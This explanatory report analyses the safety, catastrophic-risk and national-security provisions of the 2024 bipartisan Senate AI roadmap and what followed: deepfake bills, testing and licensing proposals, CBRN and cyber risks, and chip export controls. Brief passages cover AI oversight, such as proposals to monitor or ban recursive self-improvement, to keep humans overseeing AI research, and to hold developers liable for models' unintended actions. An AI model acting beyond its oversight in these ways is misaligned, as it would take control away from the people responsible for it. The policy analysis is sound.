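# Safety, Catastrophic-Risk and National Security Provisions in Chuck Schumer's 2024 AI Roadmap

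## What the roadmap was and how its election deepfake proposals fared

On May 15, 2024, four United States senators published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page roadmap advising their colleagues on artificial intelligence (AI) legislation. The four, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, were Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The roadmap is mostly about research money, jobs, health care, privacy and copyright. A handful of pages deal with the dangers of advanced AI, including deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people) in elections, untested general-purpose systems, AI-assisted weapons, and powerful models in the hands of adversaries.

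The senators had prepared for almost a year. After three briefings in the summer of 2023, they hosted nine closed-door AI Insight Forums between September 13 and December 6. The senators moderated while more than 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates argued. The last two forums, both on December 6, bear most directly on catastrophic risk. Participants in the eighth, on AI risks, differed widely on how worried to be. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the investor Martin Casado, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The ninth, on national security, included the heads of the defense firms Palantir and Anduril, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union.

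### From recommendation to law

The roadmap was not binding. Senate committees write the bills, and the committee with authority over a subject is called its committee of jurisdiction. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer told the chamber that "It's the committees that do the legislating" and that he hoped for new laws by the end of the year. Critics attacked this deference to committees, and Schumer defended it. In *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, an analysis for the law firm Covington & Burling, Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) observed that the senators did not even contemplate a comprehensive European-style AI law.

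Before a recommendation could become law, a senator had to turn it into a bill. The committee of jurisdiction debates and amends a bill at a meeting called a markup, then votes on whether to send it to the full Senate. The Senate and House must pass the same text, and the president must sign it. The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks this, and the slower route usually takes 60 votes to end debate. Any bill still unfinished when a two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

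The senators' choice of verbs shows how far toward legislation they were asking anyone to go. Their requests to committees, agencies and companies usually open with "encourages", followed by the actual request. Where they wrote "explore" or "consider whether there is a need", a committee could fully comply by looking into the matter and deciding against a law. "Consider legislation", their phrase for a ban on AI social scoring, goes a little further. Where they wrote "develop legislation", as they did for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, they were asking for a bill but leaving most of its content to the committee.

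The senators wanted federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. They took the figure from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and national defense. The commission had proposed $8 billion for fiscal year 2024, $16 billion for 2025, and $32 billion a year from 2026 onward. The senators asked the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency funding to close the gap between current spending and that level. They wanted defense money on top of this but gave no figure for it. Fechner and colleagues doubted that Congress had the political will to appropriate such sums.

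### What the senators asked for on elections

Bills on election deepfakes already existed when the roadmap was released, and a committee voted on them the same day. The roadmap's two-paragraph section on elections contains only voluntary measures. The senators encouraged committees, AI developers and deployers (the companies that put AI systems into use) to advance watermarking and content provenance for election material that AI had generated or altered. A watermark is a signal inside a picture or sound that software can detect. Content provenance is a record attached to an image, recording or text showing where it came from and whether AI made or changed it. The senators also encouraged deployers and "content providers" to put "robust protections" against "objectively false" AI content in place before the November 2024 election, while protecting First Amendment rights.

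The second paragraph points states to existing federal toolkits. The Election Assistance Commission, which supports the state and local offices that run elections, has an AI toolkit for election officials, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has a cybersecurity toolkit. The senators' list of emergency funding priorities also includes grants under the Help America Vote Act to prepare local election offices for AI and cyberattacks.

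The chapter on transparency and copyright contains a separate, more detailed set of provenance recommendations. The senators asked committees to consider legislation giving makers of generative AI software, and makers of devices such as cameras and microphones, an incentive to supply provenance information. They also asked committees to consider whether a law should require or reward online platforms for keeping information supplied by others accessible, the only recommendation in the set that raises the possibility of a requirement. Platforms could choose whether to display the information to users, though the senators suggested showing it by default.

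Suppose that a week before an election, someone clones a Senate candidate's voice to fake a recording of her admitting to taking a bribe. The cloning software attaches a provenance record, as the senators hoped. The forger then plays the clip through a loudspeaker, records it on a phone and posts the new file, which lacks the record, from an anonymous account. A watermark in the sound may or may not survive the re-recording, and a forger could avoid it by choosing software that doesn't add one.

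Under the roadmap, nobody has the job of detecting the fake. The platform should display provenance information "when available", but this clip has none. That proves little, since many genuine recordings have none either. The platform could choose to run detection software, but more likely the candidate hears the clip and protests. The senators did not specify who would then decide whether it is "objectively false", or by what test. Since they addressed deployers and content providers, each company would decide for itself, probably by weighing the candidate's word against an anonymous account's. Even if the platform concludes that the clip is fake, it may leave it up, and any duty to act would have to come from another law. The local election office may have a toolkit and perhaps a grant, but these would help it correct a lie about polling places more than a lie about a candidate.

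### The three Rules Committee bills

Hours after the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee took up three bills by its chair, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Axios (2024) called them the first major AI bills to get past a committee that year.

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770) would have banned materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of candidates for federal office, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting, and let the candidate sue. The AI Transparency in Elections Act (S. 3875) would have required a disclaimer on political ads substantially generated by AI, but not for small edits such as a changed hair color. Senator Amy Klobuchar later illustrated the difference with a video Elon Musk had shared, in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice said things she never said. As a parody, the video would be exempt from the ban but would need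 the disclaimer. According to Klobuchar's office, the third bill, the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (S. 3897), would have had the Election Assistance Commission and the National Institute of Standards and Technology report to election offices on the risks of AI, and an amendment added a report on how AI affected the 2024 elections. The bill put no duty on campaigns or platforms.

The committee approved the third bill 11–0 and the other two 9–2. The 9–2 counts understate the opposition because they leave out absent senators who voted no by proxy, including Mitch McConnell and Ted Cruz, as Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security* explains. Fechner and colleagues found no Republican on the committee in favor of either bill. But both bills had Republican sponsors outside the committee, Josh Hawley and Susan Collins for the ban and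 Lisa Murkowski for the disclaimers.

The roadmap did not produce these bills. Klobuchar had already introduced the ban in September 2023 and the disclaimer bill in March 2024, and the roadmap's elections section recommends neither a ban nor disclaimers. The closest it comes is in the copyright chapter, which suggests that committees consider whether people need protection against unauthorized use of their likeness and voice. Schumer nonetheless told the Senate on July 31 that the two bills reflected good ideas from the roadmap (Congressional Record, 2024). Klobuchar went further, recalling a consensus at the forums that federal legislation was necessary and that disclaimers would sometimes not be enough. The working group's published summary of the elections forum mentions watermarking and voter education but no such consensus.

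That same day Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the ban by unanimous consent. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, blocked it by objecting. Fischer said she shared the concern about deepfakes but thought the bill was too broad. She argued that it would cover ads made with commonly used image and video editing programs, and that its vague terms would chill protected speech. At the markup, opponents had also argued that state laws might get a deceptive ad taken down faster than the bills' federal process. Klobuchar answered that lawyers from both parties had drafted the ban narrowly to survive in court, and that states as different as Texas and Minnesota had already passed their own bans. She did not want to depend on "a patchwork of State laws" and companies' voluntary promises.

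According to PolicySoup's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, the version that Klobuchar reintroduced in 2025 covers only people who *knowingly* distribute the material, and the ban depends on whether a reasonable person would come away with a fundamentally different impression. That test should spare ordinary retouching, which weakens Fischer's point about editing software. Applying it still requires judgment, though, and a campaign lawyer deciding in October may well advise against an ad that a court would have allowed.

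The ban would have changed a good deal in the case of the faked bribe recording. The forger would have broken a federal law, and a court would have decided whether the clip was deceptive, so the missing provenance data would not have mattered. But the candidate would still have had to discover the clip and find out who made it. People who shared it in good faith would not have violated the ban, and a lawsuit filed a week before the vote would rarely finish in time. The disclaimer bill would have done less, since an anonymous post is probably not a political ad.

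None of the three bills became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Klobuchar, two other Democrats, Hawley and Collins reintroduced the ban as S. 1213 on March 31, 2025. It was sent to the Rules Committee, and LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* shows no action since. Republicans had by then won the Senate, and the committee's new chair was McConnell, who had voted against the ban by proxy. Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks federal AI bills, listed a House version in August 2026. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) reported in October that there was still no federal law specifically regulating AI-generated political ads. S. 1213 will also lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it within weeks.

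States have gone further. Solender counted four that prohibit certain political deepfakes and 27 more that require some disclosure. Colorado and Washington also require labels in a file's metadata, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). These labels are similar to the provenance records the senators had in mind.

### Deepfakes of Schumer and in the 2026 midterms

In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee posted a 30-second ad featuring a deepfake of Schumer. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) describes the AI-generated Schumer grinning and repeating "Every day gets better for us". Newsday (2025) and NOTUS confirm the account. Schumer had said those words in a print interview with the news outlet Punchbowl, but no video of him saying them existed. The committee put a small AI watermark in a corner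 of the picture.

The ad is hard to judge under any of the rules discussed so far. The quotation is accurate but the footage is invented, so a company checking for "objectively false" content could defend a decision either way. A court applying the reasonable-person test would have to decide whether the grin and the repetition changed what viewers thought Schumer meant. The disclaimer bill is the easiest to apply, and the ad already carried a form of label.

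A year later such ads were common. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026, at a cost of about $20 million. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 ads costing just under $80 million by early September, and by October 11 the total had reached 220 ads and $137 million. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a final figure of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter. That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies that the 2024 total was around $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups ran 90 percent of the ads.

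These totals include ads that deceive nobody, such as one in which the Tooth Fairy complains about the cost of living in New York, and miss ads whose use of AI nobody noticed. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported more than $10 billion in overall campaign advertising, of which $187 million is less than 2 percent. The evidence on disclosure is clearer. In the September count, 69 percent of the ads carried no AI disclaimer.

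Several of the ads were full deepfakes. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis, and a notice about AI appeared only at the 20-second mark. The script drew on Talarico's own statements, but *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) found that it altered some of his wording and dropped context. A Republican group in Georgia ran fake scenes of Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments without any disclosure, which Georgia law permits. In Michigan, a group placed the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed in an invented family photograph and disclosed this on screen and aloud.

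Campaigns and registered political groups released these ads under their own names, so nobody had to trace an anonymous forger, and viewers would have learned little more from better watermarks than from a plain disclaimer. The missing safeguard was a federal rule of the kind Klobuchar had proposed. Anonymous fakes on social media may also have been common, but a count of political advertising would not include them.

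It is harder to tell whether the ads worked. Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won his race, which shows that a heavily deepfaked candidate can still win, but not how many votes the deepfakes cost him. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported that Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Walker that viewers who know an ad is synthetic may still come away with bad feelings about the person in it. If she is right, disclaimers will remove only part of the harm.

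Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Walker that he worries less about people believing fakes than about politicians dismissing real recordings as fake. A ban on deepfakes does not address that problem, but provenance records made by the camera or microphone itself might, because they would let the owner of a genuine recording show where it came from. The four senators had asked committees to consider incentives for devices that make such records, but none of Klobuchar's three bills took up the idea.

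## Testing general-purpose AI systems and the licensing question

The roadmap's chapter on the dangers of AI systems, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", fills little more than a page. Like the elections section, it begins with a voluntary request to companies. The senators encouraged them to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards", but did not say which standards they meant. In May 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a written policy on how dangerous a model could be before the company would hold it back, but the policies differed, and either company could rewrite its own. A company following the senators' advice could therefore test its own systems and judge the results against a standard it had written itself.

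The senators addressed the rest of the chapter to committees. Their main recommendation to them is about how a future law should decide which systems to cover.

### Computation, use or capability

Experts at the forums had proposed several "risk regimes", meaning sets of rules that get stricter as the danger grows. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group mentioned two, one that sorts systems by technical size, such as the amount of computation used in training or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and one that sorts them by use. The senators preferred a capabilities-based regime, in which a system's abilities trigger the rules.

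Computation is the easiest of these to apply. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips. But computation is only a loose guide to how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computation, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. The threshold may also cover a very large model that only forecasts the weather.

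Classifying AI systems by use works well when a product has one purpose. Hiring software can face stricter rules than a spam filter, and the European Union based most of its AI Act on this approach. A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, including some its makers never designed it for, so it has no single use to classify. A model that tutors a chemistry student may help someone else make a nerve agent. European lawmakers ran into this problem late and, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, "scrambled" to amend the act to address generative models.

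A capability rule addresses the danger directly because it is based on what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Applying the rule requires testing for that capability, and tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it badly.

The senators anticipated this difficulty and wrote that, where tests cannot yet measure capabilities directly, committees should explore "proxy metrics that may be used in the interim". Computation is the obvious proxy, so the approach they had passed over could return as a stopgap. It would probably last a long time, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and any duty that applies before or during training, such as notifying the government, therefore has to rest on a proxy.

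Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the roadmap's preference for rules based on capabilities. She said in *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier 2024) that rules aimed at specific abilities of certain systems would not burden most innovation in AI and biotechnology. She regretted that the senators had not encouraged Congress to clarify who is liable when a model has certain biological capabilities. The roadmap's liability chapter does ask committees to consider whether AI companies need clearer standards in general.

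The senators also wanted the regime to protect trade secrets, leave room for innovation, cover short-, medium- and long-term risks, and change as research advances. Their risk chapter does not name any capability that should trigger a rule.

### Testing, open models and information sharing

The senators came closest to proposing mandatory testing when they asked committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", which means testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. They accepted that a requirement might sometimes be right, but left the committees to decide when, and whether to legislate.

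They also asked committees to support the development of testing methods, including red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave; sandboxes and testbeds, where they can do so without harming anyone; commercial auditing standards; and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. The list also includes physical and cyber security standards, presumably because a thief who copies a model can avoid its developer's safeguards. The senators suggested using federal purchasing to encourage these measures. Elsewhere in the roadmap they wrote, in unusually firm language for them, that the government "must" ensure proper testing of the AI systems it buys. This would not affect a company that sells only to private customers.

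The senators took no side on whether models should be open or closed, and asked committees to investigate the whole range between the two. Users reach a closed model through its developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, block customers and fix mistakes. The developer of an open model publishes the model itself. Outside researchers can then study it and small firms can build on it, but anyone can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The choice matters for testing because a developer can correct a wrong decision to release a model only if the model is closed.

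The senators also asked committees to explore whether AI needs an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, like those through which banks and electric utilities warn one another and the government about attacks. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) lists this recommendation under further study. The only item from the risk chapter that it lists as new legislation is a request for a bill to advance research on AI risks.

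The idea of a center has since gained some support. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one under the Department of Homeland Security. A year later, Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced a Senate bill, with House partners, to let AI developers share information about security threats. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) gave as the main example "distillation attacks" by foreign adversaries, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model.

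In the roadmap's spending chapter, the senators listed the US AI Safety Institute among their priorities for emergency funding but named no amount. The Commerce Department had set up the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in late 2023 to develop tests for advanced models, but the institute had no power to make companies submit to them.

### Artificial general intelligence and the eighth forum

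The senators discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, in their national security chapter. They noted that experts disagree on how to define AGI and on the threshold for reaching it. They asked committees to define AGI with expert help, estimate how likely it is and how great its risks would be, and then "develop an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis". This order is logical, but a committee that waits for experts to agree on the definition, likelihood and risks may never develop the framework.

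Intelligence agencies already monitor adversaries' work on AI, including AGI, and the senators asked committees to consider legislation to strengthen that monitoring and keep it going. They made no similar recommendation about American developers' progress toward AGI. A 2026 House proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would fill part of that gap. According to the Office of Congressman Whitesides, the bill would have a center at NIST track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own.

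Disagreement at the eighth forum helps explain why the senators were so tentative. Their summary describes some of the 17 participants as "very optimistic" and others as "quite concerned" about severe harm. Several argued for concentrating on existing and short-term harms, partly because the institutions built to address them would help with later dangers. But participants agreed that more research was needed, including on standard baselines for assessing risk.

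Attendees had disagreed widely in public that year. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed a declaration that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor who also attended, had dismissed that fear and attacked the licensing proposals based on it. All three could support more research, which is probably why research is the only subject in the risk chapter for which the senators explicitly requested a bill.

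The meeting was closed, so it is harder to tell how the argument went. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call Schumer's decision to hold closed meetings "a consequential mistake". They had objected in a letter to him in June 2023, before the forums began.

### From training to release under the roadmap

Suppose that every company had followed the roadmap and the committees had completed every study in it, but Congress had passed no law. A developer starts to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It does not have to tell anyone. The senators suggested proxy metrics but set no threshold, so nobody can say whether this model is large enough to matter. (President Biden's 2023 executive order did make developers report the largest training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January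 2025.)

After training ends, a company's own red team might find that the model can, with some coaching, help a biologist past a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The senators named no outside tester to check such a finding and did not specify how much help would be too much. Executives could compare the result with industry standards, decide that training the model to refuse such requests is enough, and set a release date. Even if a committee had by then concluded that models like this one warrant mandatory evaluation, its conclusion would not be binding.

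The company can then release the model whenever it likes, or even publish it openly, because there is no review period and no official has to approve it. It can report the red team's finding to the information-sharing center or withhold it without penalty. If someone removes the safeguards a month later, no agency has a deadline for responding or the power to order a withdrawal. A victim could sue under ordinary liability law, but the senators thought responsibility was hard to assign under that law.

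Some of this vagueness is normal in an advisory document, but other senators had already proposed more specific plans, which included licensing.

### Two licensing plans the senators passed over

Under a licensing rule, a developer may not train or release certain models without a regulator's permission. The word "license" does not appear in the roadmap, and the senators proposed no new regulator, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already recommended a licensing agency to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023.

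That subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework in September 2023. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by AI could sue.

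In April 2024, a month before the roadmap, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King offered a narrower plan that dealt only with extreme biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. It would cover models that took enormous computation to train and were either general-purpose or meant for sensitive fields such as bioengineering. Developers would notify the government before training, and their models would be evaluated before release only for safeguards against the four threats. A license would then set how widely the developer could share the model, so a low-risk model might qualify for open release while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers. The senators left open whether an existing department or a new agency should run the system.

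Their plan also shows that Congress can combine computation, use and capability. The government would select models to examine based on their computation and intended use, then decide what to do about them based on their capability.

Supporters of licensing argue that some harms, such as the spread of an openly released model, are irreversible, so checks have to come beforehand. They also argue that a company that delays a release for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless the same rule applies to both. In September 2026, a coalition of safety and consumer groups made a related case to Schumer and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition did not ask for licenses by name, but it asked for mandatory independent evaluations and for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies,"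 which is close to the opposite of relying on industry standards.

Opponents such as Ng answer that licensing would protect the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand a long wait, and would burden developers of open models most, because they cannot control later uses. They add that a regulator without reliable tests would have to guess which systems are dangerous, and that its delays would hold back useful systems too.

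How much licensing would burden small firms depends on where the threshold is set. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and a license limited to them would exempt startups, at least until ordinary models reached the threshold. The shortage of reliable tests is a more serious objection. The institute observes that a pre-release check binds only "in proportion to" the capacity of the agency behind it, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with so few labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

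### What became of these ideas

In December 2024, Romney's group turned its framework into a bill that would have put a review office in the Commerce Department, but the bill lapsed within weeks. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to join an Energy Department testing program or pay at least $1 million a day. A year later, the two were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

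In August 2024 the Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which kept much of the technical work but lost the broader safety mission. Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation and made CAISI industry's main contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and on the capabilities of foreign systems.

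The administration's attitude changed again in 2026. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its "unprecedented cyber capabilities". A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, followed. Bullock thought it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state AI laws. On July 23, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that varied by the size of the developer. A supporter quoted by the Office of Congressman Obernolte praised it for tying coverage to research and development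 spending, which is also a proxy.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and two stronger proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three on December 4, when none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

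| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests | Main rule | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Approval before release | Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, for internal use as well as release | House discussion draft |

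MONITOR is a full licensing regime, an idea the roadmap left out altogether. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. SAFE goes further in other ways. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Its weakness is that most measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

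SAFE would provide an outside tester, a standard, and an official who could stop the release, which is most of what was missing in the hypothetical case of the model that helps grow a virus. The regulator would still have to decide how much of that help to allow, and no statute can settle that without good tests.

None of the three bills is Schumer's. His most direct step on testing in 2026 was to request a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests powerful models. A September staff report from Fingerlakes1.com, *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), describes the request.

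Schumer may soon have more influence over the outcome. Democrats won both chambers in November, and he wants to be majority leader again. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, has promised mandatory, independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men on November 19 asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. His letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026) also proposed considering a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

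## CBRN and cyber threats, export controls and classified AI

In its chapter on national security, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that AI could increase the risk from bioweapons and is directly relevant to federal defenses against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The senators did not name this or any other dangerous capability in their chapter on AI risks. The national security chapter also contains their requests on cyber operations, exports of chips and models, and treating the most powerful systems as classified.

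### Biological, chemical and nuclear threats

On bioweapons, the senators asked committees to consider the recommendations of two national commissions, including any on preventing adversaries from acquiring what they would need for an AI-enhanced bioweapons program. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which also supplied the $32 billion spending target, had finished its work in 2021. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Young chaired, was about a year from its final report, so its recommendations were still incomplete.

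In its April 2025 report, the biotechnology commission warned that China was close to overtaking the United States. It asked Congress for at least $15 billion over five years and a coordinating office in the White House. The plan covered biosecurity, but most of it concerned research, manufacturing and military uses of biotechnology.

The senators' list of emergency defense spending is more concrete, though it gives no amounts. It starts with testbeds and model evaluation tools at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear warheads. A company's own testers usually cannot tell whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are accurate, because the correct answers are secret and weapons scientists are not allowed to share them. The agency's scientists can question the model in a secure setting and then advise the company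 on its safeguards without explaining why a particular answer worried them. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency on a classifier, a program that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones.

The senators also wanted the Defense, Homeland Security and Energy departments to assess and reduce AI-enhanced CBRN threats. A useful assessment would compare what an attacker could achieve with and without a model, since a model that only repeats textbook information adds little danger. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a task force with all three departments and other agencies to test models for national security risks.

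In another item, the senators ask for both progress in AI-assisted chemical and biological synthesis and safeguards against dangerous materials and pathogens. The best-known safeguard is order screening, in which companies that sell made-to-order DNA to laboratories can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. Screening works even when the buyer took advice from an open model with its safeguards removed, but a buyer can look for a supplier that does not screen. The White House had issued a screening framework in April 2024 and tied it to federal research funding. The senators did not ask committees to extend it to every supplier.

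Schumer's 2024 AI roadmap also encourages intelligence, defense and energy officials to work with developers to prevent frontier models from leaking or reconstructing classified information. Keeping classified files out of a model's training data would not prevent reconstruction, because the model might piece a secret together from public papers.

### Cyber threats

The roadmap's main cyber request is for legislation "bolstering the use of AI in U.S. cyber capabilities", a goal also included in the summary of the ninth forum. The senators did not specify whether they meant attacking foreign networks, defending American ones, or both. The word "cyber", alone or in "cybersecurity", appears on six of the roadmap's 31 pages. Two of those pages deal with election offices, and another asks for physical and cyber security standards as part of AI testing. One passage criticizes the "cyber agenda"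 of Russia and China, meaning censorship and surveillance.

None of these passages deals with attackers who use AI. The closest is a request to explore ways to deter AI-assisted fraud, especially against elderly people and veterans. The omission was avoidable even in 2024, since Romney's group had listed cyberattacks among the four extreme risks in its licensing plan a month before the roadmap.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. An attacker might run an open model or use a closed one through a resold account.

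Developers can cut off resold accounts, and the information-sharing center suggested by the senators might help find them. The center could do much less about attackers who run open models on their own machines. The best protection against those attackers is ordinary security at the organizations they target, but the senators offered those organizations little outside the passages on elections.

### How an export license works

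The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It publishes a list of controlled items with technical thresholds, such as a chip's processing power. An exporter checks whether its product is on the list, and then whether the destination, buyer or intended use triggers a restriction. If so, the exporter usually must apply for a license, which BIS reviews with the Defense, State and Energy departments. BIS can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. It can also announce how it will treat a class of applications, for example by presuming denial or by reviewing each case on its merits.

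In January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese companies wanted for training and running AI models. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quotes some of the conditions. The Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, and an independent tester in the United States must verify the chip's performance and security. The system therefore relies partly on promises from buyers that American officials cannot easily inspect.

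Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, the Republican chairs of two House committees, described other weaknesses after a classified briefing in April. In a statement published by the House Intelligence Committee (2026), they accused China of using smuggling, remote access and distillation. Smugglers typically ship chips through a third country. Remote users rent time on chips in data centers outside China, so no chip has to enter the country. Distillation lets a developer gain some of a better model's ability without its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the chips used to train it.

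### Chips: what the senators asked for and what followed

The senators wanted emergency money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to buy computer systems and data analysis software, hire staff, and get more help from other agencies in monitoring compliance. The bureau had about $191 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee American technology exports worldwide. The senators also asked committees to ensure that BIS manages critical technologies "proactively" and to investigate whether it needs new authority. As part of that investigation, the committees were to examine the feasibility of on-chip security mechanisms. These are features built into an AI chip that can, for example, verify its location or restrict its use.

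To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place could send it a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out Beijing, which is roughly 4,500 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, though the missing replies would give inspectors a reason to visit.

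The Chip Security Act, which Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would go beyond a feasibility study and require Commerce to establish security mechanisms for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists location checks as one option, along with on-site audits and certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips.

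Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's version mentions only "periodic" audits, which could let a company move incriminating items elsewhere before the auditors arrive. Rehman also thinks the deadline of up to a year for imposing a mechanism is too long. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the quoted text supports the point about audits because it doesn't require surprise visits.

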